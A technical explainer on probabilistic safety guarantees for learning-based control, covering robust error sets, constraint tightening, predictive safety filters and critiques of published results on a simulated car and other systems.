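If e is in E and m is in the model error set, the right side of the first condition is at most τ₀·α + τ₁. By the second condition, this sum is at most α, so the next error is also in E. Roughly, τ₀ measures how much of the old squared error carries over to the next step, and τ₁ measures how much the new model error can add.

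The first condition has to hold for infinitely many pairs of e and m, but both sides are quadratic. Moving everything to the left and collecting terms turns it into a single matrix inequality, in which the semicolon starts the second row of blocks:

[A′·P·A − τ₀·P, A′·P ; P·A, P − τ₁·Q⁻¹] ⪯ 0

This means the matrix is negative semidefinite, which a standard solver can check. The second condition in Wabersich and colleagues' preprint has an undefined factor in front of τ₁. That factor has to be 1 for the model error set as they state it.

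The designer wants the smallest α. With P fixed, the only difficulty is that the second condition multiplies two unknowns, τ₀ and α. For any given α, both conditions are linear in the multipliers, so the solver can quickly check whether a suitable pair exists. A pair that works for one α also works for every larger α, because τ₀ is at most 1. The designer can therefore use bisection, starting with one value that fails and one that works, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the boundary.

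In the running example, A is 0.5 and P can be 1. The matrix becomes

[0.25 − τ₀, 0.5 ; 0.5, 1 − τ₁/w_max²]

With τ₀ = 0.5 and τ₁ = 2·w_max², the matrix has diagonal entries −0.25 and −1 and determinant 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so it is negative semidefinite. The second condition gives α ≥ τ₁/(1 − τ₀) = 4·w_max², and the smallest such α gives E a half-width of 2·w_max. This agrees with the rule from the first section that a robust invariant interval needs a half-width of twice the bound. Other multipliers give larger sets. For example, τ₀ = 0.8 gives a half-width of 2.7·w_max.

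For the model learned from 100 samples, w_max is 0.093 and the half-width is 0.186. A bisection that starts with half-widths of 0.1 and 0.3 would accept 0.2, reject 0.15, and come within 0.0002 of the answer after ten tests.

In higher dimensions the result depends on P. Wabersich and colleagues take P from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that chooses the feedback by minimising a quadratic cost. This P always works for some α, because the cost of the remaining error falls at every step when there is no disturbance. But a shape that suits the cost need not suit the limits, and the paper points to a more advanced method that gives smaller sets. If P is also unknown, bisection on α is not enough, because τ₀ then multiplies a matrix of unknowns. Fiacchini and Alamo mention solving this kind of problem on a grid of multiplier values.

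### Adding the two sets

Let R_noise be a probabilistic reachable set for e_noise at level p_noise. Wabersich and colleagues' combination lemma states that the Minkowski sum

R = E ⊕ R_noise

which contains every sum of a point of E and a point of R_noise, is a probabilistic reachable set for the whole error at level p_model × p_noise. With 98% for each part, the level is 96.04%.

The proof uses the fact that e is in R whenever e_model is in E and e_noise is in R_noise, and multiplies the probabilities of these two events "due to independence". But the two errors are not independent. In the running example, the model error is (a − 1)·x(k), and x(k) contains all the noise so far. If a is above 1, a gust that pushes e_noise to the right also makes e_model drift to the right at later steps.

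The lemma is still correct, and the proof needs only a different event. Let G be the event that the true model lies in the credible set. If G occurs, e_model stays in E whatever the noise does, so

Pr(e(k) ∈ R) ≥ Pr(G and e_noise(k) ∈ R_noise)

Whether G occurs depends only on the true model and the data already collected, while e_noise(k) depends only on noise during the run. If that noise is independent of the model and the data, the level is p_model × p_noise.

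This independence fails if the designer computes the credible set from the same run, because the noise in e_noise has then also affected the posterior. The union bound still holds in that case: each part fails with probability at most 2%, so at least one fails with probability at most 4%, and the level is 96% instead of 96.04%. The difference is so small that a careful designer might as well use the union bound from the start.

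### Tightening the limits

If the error is in R with probability 96%, the state meets its limits with at least that probability as long as the nominal state z satisfies

z + e ∈ X for every e in R

Control theorists write this as z ∈ X ⊖ R. For a limit of the form h′·x ≤ 1, it becomes

h′·z ≤ 1 − √(α·h′·P⁻¹·h) − √(r·h′·Σ·h)

where the first root is the furthest that E extends in the direction h and the second is the furthest that the noise ellipsoid extends. The designer therefore never has to compute the shape of the Minkowski sum, which in general is not an ellipsoid.

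In the running example the margin is 0.186 + 0.269 = 0.455, and the plan has to stay within 0.545 of zero. More data reduce only the model part:

| Samples | Model part | Noise part | Margin | Room for the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.372 | 0.269 | 0.641 | 0.359 |
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.269 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| 400 | 0.093 | 0.269 | 0.362 | 0.638 |
| 1,600 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.315 | 0.685 |

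Quadrupling the number of samples halves the model part of the margin, so the first few hundred samples bring most of the reduction. The margin never falls below the noise floor of 0.269, however much data is collected. With six samples or fewer, the margin exceeds 1 and no plan is possible. For the simulated car, the margin reduced the allowed distance from the centre line from 1 metre to 0.87 metres.

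The input needs a margin too, because the feedback adds −0.5·e to the planned input. Here that margin is half of 0.455, or 0.227. Stronger feedback shrinks the state margin but enlarges the input margin. With a gain of −1, A is zero and both margins are 0.326. Weaker feedback enlarges the state margin, especially the model part. With a gain of −0.1, A is 0.9, the noise part doubles to 0.534, and the model part grows fivefold to 0.93.

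The designer could treat the estimate as exact and use only the noise margin. *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022) describes this as common practice in the literature. Suppose the plan stays at 0.731, the highest value the noise margin allows, and the true a is 1.047, the upper end of the 98% credible interval. The state then settles around 0.81 and exceeds the limit in about 5% of steps, instead of the 1% the designer expected on that side.

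With both parts included and the same true a, the plan stays at 0.545 and the state exceeds the limit in about 0.04% of steps, far less than the 4% allowed. Most of this caution comes from w_max, which is based on the error the model would make at |x| = 2, although the state hardly ever goes beyond 1.

Replanning more often does not replace the margin. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) distinguishes the two and adds that the protection depends on the disturbance bounds and on whether the model and error analysis are valid.

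### Dividing the risk

Wabersich and colleagues let the designer choose any p_model and p_noise whose product meets the required level. In the running example, the choice has little effect on the margin. The best division assigns a 2.4% risk to the noise and 1.6% to the model, which reduces the margin from 0.455 to 0.453. Assigning only 0.1% to the model raises the margin to 0.50.

The division of risk matters much more if the designer knows only the variance of the noise and must use the Chebyshev bound. With 2% for each part, the margin is 1.003 and no plan fits inside the limit. With 3.7% for the noise and 0.3% for the model, the margin falls to 0.84, because the extra risk allowed for the noise shrinks the Chebyshev width substantially, while the smaller risk allowed for the model widens the Gaussian posterior bound only a little.

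For a whole-run guarantee, the designer counts the noise risk at every step but the model risk only once, however long the run, because E holds at all steps simultaneously if the true model is in the credible set. For a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps, the designer could allow a 0.5% risk for the model and divide the other 0.5% among the steps. The margin is then 0.225 + 0.527 = 0.75 with 100 samples and 0.64 with 400.

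The two kinds of failure also differ in how long they last. After an unusual gust, the feedback usually brings the state back within a few steps. If the true model is outside the credible set, the error can persist for the whole run and recur in every later run. A chance constraint at each step counts both failures equally, but a designer who wants to avoid long excursions has a reason to assign less of the allowed failure probability to model error.

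### Why the unknown parameter is not another noise source

Skipping the robust set and treating the unknown parameter as one more random disturbance understates the error. A single covariance would then cover everything, but epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce, would be treated as aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) uses these common names for the two kinds.

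Take a scalar system with closed-loop factor A between 0 and 1, and let the model error be an unknown constant c with standard deviation s. The error settles where e = A·e + c, so its standard deviation is s/(1 − A). If the designer instead draws a new c at every step, the draws partly cancel and the standard deviation is only s/√(1 − A²). The shortcut therefore understates the spread by a factor of

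√((1 + A)/(1 − A))

This is 1.7 for A = 0.5 and 4.4 for A = 0.9. If c were the only source of error, an interval designed to contain the true error with probability 98% would miss it with probability 18% for A = 0.5 and 59% for A = 0.9.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect with 20,000 simulated trajectories in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. They compared two versions of the system x(k+1) = 0.95·x(k) + θ + w(k), one with a single random θ for the whole trajectory and one with a new θ drawn at each step. The second version had a significantly smaller spread. By the formula above, the contribution of θ to the spread differs by a factor of 6.2. They found the same problem when θ was an uncertain gain that multiplied the state, as a does in the running example.

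The mistake is easy to make with a Gaussian process, which behaves like an unknown constant when its length scale is long and like fresh noise when its length scale is very short. At any single state, the two cases can have the same mean and variance, and established prediction methods use only those two quantities. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) also criticises earlier work for assuming that successive predicted states are independent, and extends the analysis to continuous time.

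Hewing and colleagues propose several ways to keep the correlation. The exact method draws the first predicted state, adds it to the data, draws the second state from the updated process, and repeats this for each later state. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. A second method needs less computation. It draws a whole function, built from a limited number of basis functions, and simulates the system with it. With ten basis functions, the results were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact method. A third method linearises the dynamics around the mean prediction. It was nearly perfect for the constant offset but made significant errors for the uncertain gain.

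### The stochastic differential equation

In continuous time, the same shortcut replaces an unknown parameter with Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of independent noise. This gives a stochastic differential equation, for which many stability theorems exist. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics*, identified this substitution in four papers on learning-based control from 2015 to 2021.

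Their first counterexample is a system that moves at an unknown constant speed θ, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. After time t, its position is θ·t, which has variance t². After the substitution, the position is a Brownian motion with variance t. At t = 100, the true standard deviation is 100, but the substitution gives 10.

The substituted answer depends on the unit of time. If the standard deviation of the speed is one metre per second, the true position after a minute has a standard deviation of 60 metres. The substitution gives 7.7 metres if the designer measures time in seconds, but 60 metres if they use minutes.

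The second counterexample adds feedback. The state x changes at the rate (θ + κ)·x, where θ has mean θ̄ and variance 1, and the designer sets the gain κ to −(θ̄ + 1). On average the state decays at rate 1. But whenever θ exceeds its mean by more than 1, which happens with probability 16%, the state grows exponentially. In the substituted system the state is

x(t) = x(0)·exp(−1.5·t + B(t))

where B(t) is the Brownian motion. Since B(t) typically grows only like √t, the state goes to zero with probability one. A proof of stability for the substituted system would therefore approve a controller that fails for about one in six possible systems.

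Lew and colleagues conclude that the guarantees in the four papers do not necessarily hold for systems whose parameters are uncertain but fixed. They don't rule out that the substitution is sometimes cautious. Brownian motion is much rougher than the path of the true system, and they conjecture that over long horizons a standard controller may stabilise the true system better than the substituted one. Their suggested alternatives include confidence sets that hold jointly over time, the approach used for the robust set E.

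E allows the model error to change at every step, but in the running example it is no wider than a constant error of w_max would require.

A probabilistic treatment can also be correct if it keeps the parameter fixed, as Fiacchini and Alamo's correlation bound does for a constant disturbance. If the model error were a constant with a standard deviation of 0.04, the posterior uncertainty at x = 2 after 100 samples, their method would give a total margin of 0.327 at 98%, considerably less than 0.455 at 96%. But the model error is (a − 1)·x(k), which changes with the state and is not jointly Gaussian with the noise, so the 98% would not be proven.

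### Margins that depend on the plan

The model error grows with the distance from zero, so a plan near zero needs a smaller margin than a plan near the limit. Moussa and Fiacchini (2025), in *Covariance Propagation and Stabilization for Tube-Based Stochastic MPC*, derive this dependence exactly for linear systems whose parameters fluctuate at random. Their covariance recursion contains an additional term in z·z′, so the designer must know the plan to compute the spread of the error. They assume that the parameters take new, independent values at each step, and Moussa and colleagues also require the current parameters to be independent of the current state. A parameter that is unknown but fixed violates both assumptions, because it has influenced every earlier state.

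*Stochastic MPC with robustness to bounded parametric uncertainty* (Arcari, Iannelli and colleagues, 2022) handles a fixed parameter by splitting the state differently. One part follows the true dynamics without noise. Because those dynamics are unknown, the controller plans a sequence of sets that contains this part for every model in a bounded set. The other part contains only noise, but it decays at the true closed-loop rate, which is also unknown. The method therefore computes a "robustified" noise set that has the required probability under every model in the bounded set.

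In the running example, the credible interval for a runs from 0.953 to 1.047, so the closed-loop factor is between 0.453 and 0.547. The slowest decay increases the noise part of the margin only from 0.269 to 0.278. Holding the plan at z adds a drift of at most 0.103·z, because the model error is now proportional to the plan. The plan can therefore go up to 0.655, compared with 0.545 under the fixed margin. Splitting the margin this way also removes the need for an assumption about the model error outside the outer region.

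In return, the controller must optimise over sets instead of a single path while it runs, and one feedback gain must stabilise every model in the set. Arcari and colleagues assume that the set contains the true parameter. If the designer uses a credible set, the combination argument with the event G again gives 96.04%.

### Caution about the model, averages for the noise

The two kinds of uncertainty can also enter the controller's objective instead of its limits. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, do this for nonlinear systems. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions at each step, carries out the first, and then plans again. Their version chooses the policy μ that solves

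minimise over μ the maximum over θ in the credible set of E[cost under θ and μ]

where the expectation is over the noise. The controller thus prepares for the worst plausible model but only for average noise. As data arrive, the credible set shrinks and the controller becomes less cautious.

To make the problem tractable, the method takes the maximum over θ separately at each planning step. The worst model may then differ from one step to the next, although the true model stays the same. This relaxation can only increase the estimated cost, so it is conservative, as the robust set E is when it lets the model error vary.

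In simulation, the controller had to swing up a pole of unknown mass and length on a cart. It used a 90% credible set and planned five steps ahead. Over 50 runs, it had the lowest cost and tracking error of four controllers. A controller that planned for the worst case over a fixed set of parameters had the fewest violations of the angle limit but the highest cost. It also learned the parameters less accurately, because its cautious movements produced less informative data. The new controller had fewer violations than the other two, one of which treated the posterior mean as the true parameters while the other averaged over the posterior.

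The violation counts are hard to interpret as a measure of safety. The limit on the pole's angle was π, which is also the upright position the controller was trying to reach, so any overshoot in that direction counted as a violation.

Li and colleagues prove that the system is eventually stable, but their proof is not a safety certificate. They assume that the planning problem always has a solution and leave the formal treatment of constraints to future work. They also assume that the credible set contains the true parameter. Their update rule makes this assumption harder to satisfy because it accepts a new credible set only if it lies inside the old one, so if an early set excludes the true parameter, every later set does too.

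## How does the certificate filter a learning controller's actions?

The safety margin limits the nominal trajectory, but a learning program proposes one input at a time instead of planning a nominal trajectory. In the simulated car, a safety filter has a tenth of a second to accept or change each input. A predictive safety filter searches for a path that the system could follow after the input to reach a set of states the designer already knows to be safe. It accepts the input if such a path exists without breaking any limit.

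### The filter with a known model

Suppose for now that the designer knows f exactly and that there is no noise. Control theorists call the known safe set the terminal set, here written X_f. It lies inside the limits and comes with a simple backup rule that keeps the state in it forever. For a car, the terminal set could be driving straight along the centre of the road. At each step the filter measures x(k), receives the proposed input u_L, and solves

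minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖ over the inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1}

subject to x₀ = x(k) and xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ)

xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U for i = 0, …, N−1

x_N ∈ X_f

The machine receives u₀, and the rest of the sequence is the backup plan. If the proposed input has a backup plan, the smallest distance is zero and the filter passes the input unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest input that has one.

In a noise-free version of the running example, a = 1, the input limit is |u| ≤ 0.5, and the terminal set is the single point zero. The state is 0.4 and the learning program proposes 0.5, which would move the state to 0.9. With a horizon of N = 2, only one step would remain to get back to zero, and no allowed input is large enough. The filter applies 0.1 instead, because the state then moves to 0.5 and an input of −0.5 brings it back to zero. With N = 3, two steps would remain, which is enough to return from 0.9,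 so the filter leaves the proposed 0.5 unchanged.

At the next step, the remaining inputs of the old backup plan still lead into X_f, and the backup rule supplies one more input to restore the plan's full length. So if a plan exists at one step, one exists at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

Wabersich and colleagues point out that a planning horizon too short for good performance is often long enough for safety. Planning a few seconds ahead can show that a car is still able to brake. A comfortable ride requires accounting for what happens further ahead, which the learning program can do.

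The filter plans a sequence of inputs instead of computing the set of all safe states. A grid over that set would need terabytes of memory for a six-variable car model, as an earlier section calculated. With two inputs and a horizon of 30 steps, the filter chooses only 60 numbers, but it must choose them again at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their version for nonlinear systems on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and four inputs.

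That version confines the plans to regions where the model is reliable. If no full-length plan exists at some step, its filter shortens the horizon by one step for each step since its last success. After N steps without success, the backup rule of the terminal set takes over.

### The probabilistic problem

With noise and an estimated model, the filter plans the nominal trajectory and leaves the deviations to the feedback. Let A₀ and B₀ hold the estimated coefficients of the state and the input, and let K be the feedback gain, so that the matrix A of the earlier sections is A₀ + B₀·K. Let R be the combined error set from the previous section. Wabersich and colleagues' filter solves

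minimise ‖u_L − v₀ − K·(x(k) − z₀)‖ over the planned inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1}

subject to z₀ = z(k) and zᵢ₊₁ = A₀·zᵢ + B₀·vᵢ

zᵢ ∈ X ⊖ R and vᵢ ∈ U ⊖ K·R for i = 0, …, N−1

z_N ∈ Z_f

It then applies u(k) = v₀ + K·(x(k) − z(k)) and updates the nominal state to z(k+1) = A₀·z(k) + B₀·v₀. The nominal state starts at z(0) = x(0). The terminal set Z_f must lie inside the tightened limits, and its backup rule may use only inputs in U ⊖ K·R. If the state and input limits must hold with different probabilities, p_x and p_u, the designer computes a separate R for each.

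In the running example with 100 samples, the tightened limits are |z| ≤ 0.545 and |v| ≤ 0.273. Suppose the nominal state is 0.3, noise has pushed the true state to 0.4, and the learning program proposes an input of 0.3. The feedback contributes −0.05, so v₀ would have to be 0.35 to match the proposal. That is above the limit on v and would take the nominal state to 0.65, which is also above its limit. The largest v₀ that keeps the nominal state within 0.545 is 0.245, so the filter applies an input of 0.195. The plan can then bring the nominal state from 0.545 to zero in two more steps, so a horizon of three is long enough.

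The filter can pass a proposed input u_L unchanged even with the feedback term. Choosing v₀ = u_L − K·(x(k) − z(k)) makes the applied input equal to u_L, whatever the deviation. The proposal then affects the nominal state through v₀, and the resulting nominal state must satisfy the constraints.

### Why the guarantee holds

According to the main theorem of Wabersich and colleagues, if the problem has a solution at time 0, it has one at every later step, and the system satisfies

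Pr(x(k) ∈ X) ≥ p_x and Pr(u(k) ∈ U) ≥ p_u for every k ≥ 0

whatever inputs the learning program proposes.

A plan always exists. If the plan at step k consists of the inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1} and the states z₀, …, z_N, then the nominal state at step k+1 is exactly z₁, because the filter calculates it from the model rather than measuring it. The inputs v₁, …, v_{N−1}, followed by the backup rule's input at z_N, therefore satisfy all the constraints again. No constraint contains the measured state, so a gust of any size changes only the objective.

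The guarantee is probabilistic because of the error, which follows e(k+1) = A·e(k) + m(k) + w(k), as in the previous section. The planned input v₀ does not appear in this recursion, so the filter can change its plan without affecting the error. The error starts at zero and follows the recursion for which the designer computed R, so it lies in R with at least the required probability at each step. The nominal state always lies in X ⊖ R, so the true state z(k) + e(k) lies in X whenever the error lies in R. The same argument with K·e(k) covers the input. If the designer uses the wider set for a whole run of fixed length, the guarantee covers the whole run.

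A learning program reacts to past noise, so its choices are correlated with the error. After a gust to the right, for example, it might steer further to the right. The safety guarantee still holds, because the nominal state always meets the tightened limits and the program can't influence the noise. The program's inputs do affect the model part of the error, but the robust set covers every model error within its bound. Even a program that could foresee every gust couldn't push the violation probability above the allowed level. The theorem also holds if the program performs badly or never converges.

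### Why the filter does not reset the nominal state

Conventional tube controllers reset the nominal state to the measured state at each step. The reset is safe with bounded noise, because a robust margin ensures that a plan exists from wherever the state lands, but it isn't safe with Gaussian noise. In the running example, if the plan stays at 0.545, the measured state is beyond 0.545 about half the time, and no plan that starts there meets the tightened limit.

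Controllers that reset anyway need a recovery rule for such cases, and they usually lose the strict guarantee as a result. Hewing and Zeilinger's earlier controller resets whenever a plan from the measured state exists and otherwise continues from the predicted state. Resets then depend on the noise, so the error no longer follows the fixed recursion. Their proof requires independent noise with a single-peaked distribution, and symmetric reachable sets.

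*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) avoids these conditions by never resetting. The feedback is called indirect because the measured state influences the plan only through the cost function. The method also accepts noise that is correlated in time, as long as the designer has a valid reachable set for it. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated four-room building, where the outside temperature at one hour strongly affects the temperature in the following hours.

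### What the guarantee gives up

The theorem's probability is the one a designer could calculate at time 0. It averages over all possible noise sequences and does not describe the risk from the system's current state.

Suppose the model in the running example is exact, so that the margin covers only noise, and the plan stays at 0.731. At a typical step, the state exceeds the upper limit with probability 1%. If a gust pushes the state to 1.03, the feedback brings it back to 0.88 on average, and the chance of exceeding the limit at the next step is about 12%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such gusts are rare, but the higher risk still matters to a passenger when one occurs.

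The filter can also be too strict. If noise has pushed the state inwards to 0.5 while the nominal state is at 0.731, the filter reduces a proposed input of 0.2 to about 0.12, even though the original input had only about a 0.1% chance of leading to a violation at the next step.

Ignoring the measured state in the constraints matters more when the model is wrong. Hewing and colleagues tested this on a simulated object with a position and a velocity, whose speed had to stay below a limit with probability 80%. They ran each controller 1,000 times, once with the correct model and once with an actuator that had only a fifth of the assumed strength. The violation rates are for the worst time step:

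| Use of the measured state in planning | Violations, correct model | Violations, weak actuator | Average cost, weak actuator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.3% | 21.7% | 130 |
| In the cost (indirect feedback) | 8.0% | 19.8% | 91 |
| Reset whenever possible | 6.9% | 11.0% | 146 |
| In the cost, with a penalty for predicted violations | not reported | 11.3% | 117 |

With the weak actuator, indirect feedback produced violations at almost the allowed rate of 20%. The penalty in the last row nearly halved the violations without affecting the proof, because it leaves the constraints unchanged. A designer could add such a penalty to the safety filter too, but the filter would then change some inputs that the certificate allows. Wang and colleagues, whose polytopic sets are described in an earlier section, optimise only the nominal trajectory, as in the first row.

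*Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) does put the measured state into the constraints. At each step, the controller calculates how likely the previous plan is to meet each limit, given the noise that has just occurred. The new plan must do at least as well, which is always possible because the previous plan itself meets this requirement. In the example above, the required probability for the next step falls from 99% to 88% after the gust. If the noise had instead moved the state to 0.6, the required probability would have risen to 99.96%. These conditional probabilities average out to the original 99%, so the guarantee from time 0 still holds.

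This approach lets the controller choose new feedback gains while it runs. Under indirect feedback, that would invalidate the proof, because the gains would depend on past noise and the error would no longer evolve independently of the planning. Bartos and colleagues simulated the heating of a room that had to stay above 21 °C with probability 70%. With indirect feedback and gains optimised at each step, the room met the limit in 0% of runs at the worst time step. Their two versions achieved 69.4% and 69.7%, both within sampling error of the 70% target over 5,000 runs. An older method that turns the probabilistic limit into a worst-case one achieved 91.2%, so it heated the room more than necessary.

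The better version reduced the control cost by only 5%, and each step took 22 milliseconds to compute instead of 2. Designing the terminal set for this system with three state variables took about 45 minutes. The method assumes an exact model, and Bartos and colleagues leave uncertain systems to future work.

They also mention that, with unbounded noise, no such method can respect a hard limit on the input, because a large enough error requires a correction beyond that limit. The safety filter therefore treats the input limit as a chance constraint. But a real steering motor cannot exceed its range even once. When it saturates, the machine receives a different input from the one assumed in the proof, and the error no longer follows the recursion.

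### How past plans enlarge the terminal set

A small terminal set restricts the learning program because every plan has to end there. Suppose the horizon in the running example is two steps and Z_f is the single point zero. The nominal state can then move at most 0.273 from zero, since it must be able to return in one step.

Once the filter has found a plan that goes to 0.273 and back, and another that goes to −0.273 and back, every point between them also has a proven way back. The interval |z| ≤ 0.273 can therefore become the new terminal set, and the next plans can go out to 0.545, the tightened limit. Wabersich and colleagues enlarged the terminal set this way in the car simulation, starting from a single point.

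Under their general rule, the new terminal set is the union of the old one and the convex hull of all past planned states, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. In the proof, if a point is a weighted average of planned states, the filter applies the same weighted average of their planned inputs. Because the nominal dynamics are linear and the limits are convex, the averaged plan respects the limits, and the next state is the same weighted average of the next planned states.

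The printed rule has a gap, however. Each plan's last state lies in the old terminal set, and the backup rule may move it to a point that no plan has visited. Averaging that point with planned states can give a state outside both the hull of the plans and the old set. The new terminal set should therefore be the convex hull of the planned states and the old set together, assuming the old set is convex. This matches the printed rule when the old set contains only zero, because every plan then ends there.

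The filter can make this change during a run because any plan that ended in the smaller terminal set remains valid with the larger one.

For nonlinear systems, a mixture of two safe plans may be unsafe. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) therefore add only the tubes around past plans to the set, not the points between them. This set is hard to optimise over, so they use a convex approximation in their implementation, which makes it somewhat less rigorous.

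### Updating the model between runs

New data can also improve the model and shrink the margin, but the designer should update them between runs. The theorem assumes the same model and error set from time 0, so changing either during a run invalidates several steps of the proof.

A plan made under the old model may not work under the new one. If the estimate of a changes from 1 to 1.05, a plan that held the nominal state at 0.545 with no input now moves it to 0.572, beyond the old tightened limit. The filter then loses recursive feasibility unless the new margin happens to be small enough.

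The existing error may also be too large for the new error set, which is valid only for errors that start inside it. The robust set for the model error has a half-width of 0.186 with 100 samples and 0.093 with 400. If the model part of the error is 0.15 when the filter switches from the first set to the second, then in the worst case the error shrinks towards 0.093 but never enters the new set.

A model learned from the current run is not independent of that run's noise (see the previous section), so the designer can no longer multiply the two probability levels.

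At the start of a new run, the filter can set z(0) = x(0), which resets the error to zero. The new noise is independent of the old data. The stored plans followed the old model, so the designer has to recompute the terminal set. The designer also has to check that a plan exists from the starting state, and the run must not start without one.

Frauenknecht and colleagues also update their model only between episodes. They keep their old plans by assuming monotonic improvement, meaning that the estimated noise never grows and the region where the model is reliable never shrinks. This is a strong assumption, since retraining a neural network on more data can make it worse in places.

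### The car simulation

Wabersich and colleagues tested the probabilistic filter on a simulated car with six state variables: two for position, and one each for heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. The learning program chose the requested steering angle and acceleration. The filter planned 30 steps ahead, or three seconds, and the required probability was 98% at each step. The model and the margins came from 30 seconds of driving data.

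The learning program adjusted the gains of a linear control rule by Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the costs of earlier attempts to choose the next one. The method had no information about the edge of the road. Unlike the unprotected car, the car with the filter never left the road in the first 30 episodes. Each episode's cost covers 60 steps, so a 2% violation rate would have allowed about 36 violations over these roughly 1,800 steps. The margins were therefore cautious in this test.

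The filter intervened often in the first episode and much less after 30 episodes. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, learning was slightly slower with the filter, and the final cost was slightly higher on average. The higher cost is expected because the filter removes some of the available inputs.

A filter can also slow learning because it changes how the system responds to the program's inputs. Wabersich and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the learning objective for the difference between the proposed and applied inputs. They also show that the applied input changes continuously with the state and the proposed input, because the filter's optimization problem is convex. The derivative of the applied input can be computed, so gradient-based learning methods can take the filter into account.

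The printed limits are:

| Quantity | Original limits | Tightened limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the centre line (m) | 1 | 0.87 |
| Steering angle (rad) | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Speed (m/s) | 19.8 | 19.97 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | −6 to 2 | −4.97 to 0.44 |
| Requested steering angle (rad) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Requested acceleration (m/s²) | −6 to 2 | −5.4 to 1.3 |

Tightening the limits removes little of the road available to the car but 78% of its forward acceleration. Some of the numbers must be wrong. The speed limit rises from 19.8 to 19.97, although tightening can only lower it. The error set is symmetric, so the acceleration margins should be equal, but they are 1.03 at the lower limit and 1.56 at the upper one. The requested steering angle has no margin, although the feedback must use part of the steering range.

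A more serious problem is that the car is nonlinear, while the posterior covers only linear models. In the simulator, the sideways velocity is the speed times the sine of the heading. A small change in heading therefore moves the car sideways twice as fast at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s, but a linear model has a single coefficient for this effect. More data make the posterior more certain about the best single coefficient, which is still wrong at most speeds. The theorem requires the model error set to contain the true error with the stated probability. The paper doesn't show that it does for this car, so the 98% figure is unproven here, although the simulation shows that the filter can work well.

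### Later predictive controllers and filters

Several later methods keep the simulated nominal state. *LQG for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) extends indirect feedback to noisy measurements by estimating the state with a Kalman filter. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) extends the guarantee to nonlinear systems with unbounded noise, assuming a known bound on the noise covariance. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) starts from the measured state when a plan exists from there and from the predicted state otherwise.

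Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, also plan a noise-free trajectory inside a reduced safe set. They derive a tight bound on how far the noisy trajectory strays from the noise-free one, which makes safety probabilities such as 99.99% practical. Their method works with any standard predictive controller. The evidence so far comes from numerical experiments.

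Frauenknecht and colleagues replace the Bayesian linear model with an ensemble of neural networks, which can learn more complicated dynamics. The model is uncertain where the networks disagree. For each state and input, the filter divides the estimated noise variance by the total variance, which also includes the disagreement. This ratio is close to 1 where the networks agree, and every plan must stay where the ratio exceeds a threshold. This stops the filter from relying on a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong.

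The proof by Frauenknecht and colleagues relies on the strong assumptions that the noise is bounded and that the networks' combined prediction has no bias in the region where the networks agree. Wabersich and colleagues instead bound the model error within this kind of region. The no-bias assumption can fail because networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong.

In simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone with 12 state variables, their filter led to substantially fewer failures during learning than an earlier neural-network filter. The final controllers performed about as well as those trained without a filter. The tested version left out the feedback and calculated the tube more simply, so the formal guarantee does not apply to it. Frauenknecht and colleagues name slow computation as a main limitation and leave hardware tests to future work.

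A filter that stays as close as possible to one proposed action can keep a system safe but stop it from finishing its task. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) addresses this for a learned parking policy that offers four possible manoeuvres with different weights. Its filter looks for the safe trajectory with the highest likelihood under all four together. In 100 simulated parking tasks, the filter reached a goal 98 times with a one-second horizon and 99 times with a two-second horizon, without any collisions. With the longer horizon, a filter that followed only the most likely manoeuvre succeeded in all 50 tasks with an open layout but failed in all 50 where a wall blocked that manoeuvre, because the car stopped in front of the wall.

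Jun and Joa assume a known model without noise, and their problem has no terminal set to guarantee that a plan will exist at the next step. The simulated car can drop to zero speed within one 0.1-second step, so stopping is an easy backup, but a heavier or faster vehicle would need a terminal set.

Other filters learn to intervene without using a model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no violations in simulation, even at noise levels where a conventional predictive filter could not find a plan.

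### Tests on hardware

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studies the effect of running the filter during training, with experiments on a small Crazyflie 2.0 drone. If a designer adds the filter only after training, the controller and the filter can work against each other, which degrades performance and can make the inputs chatter. Training with the filter lets the controller adapt to it and improves performance.

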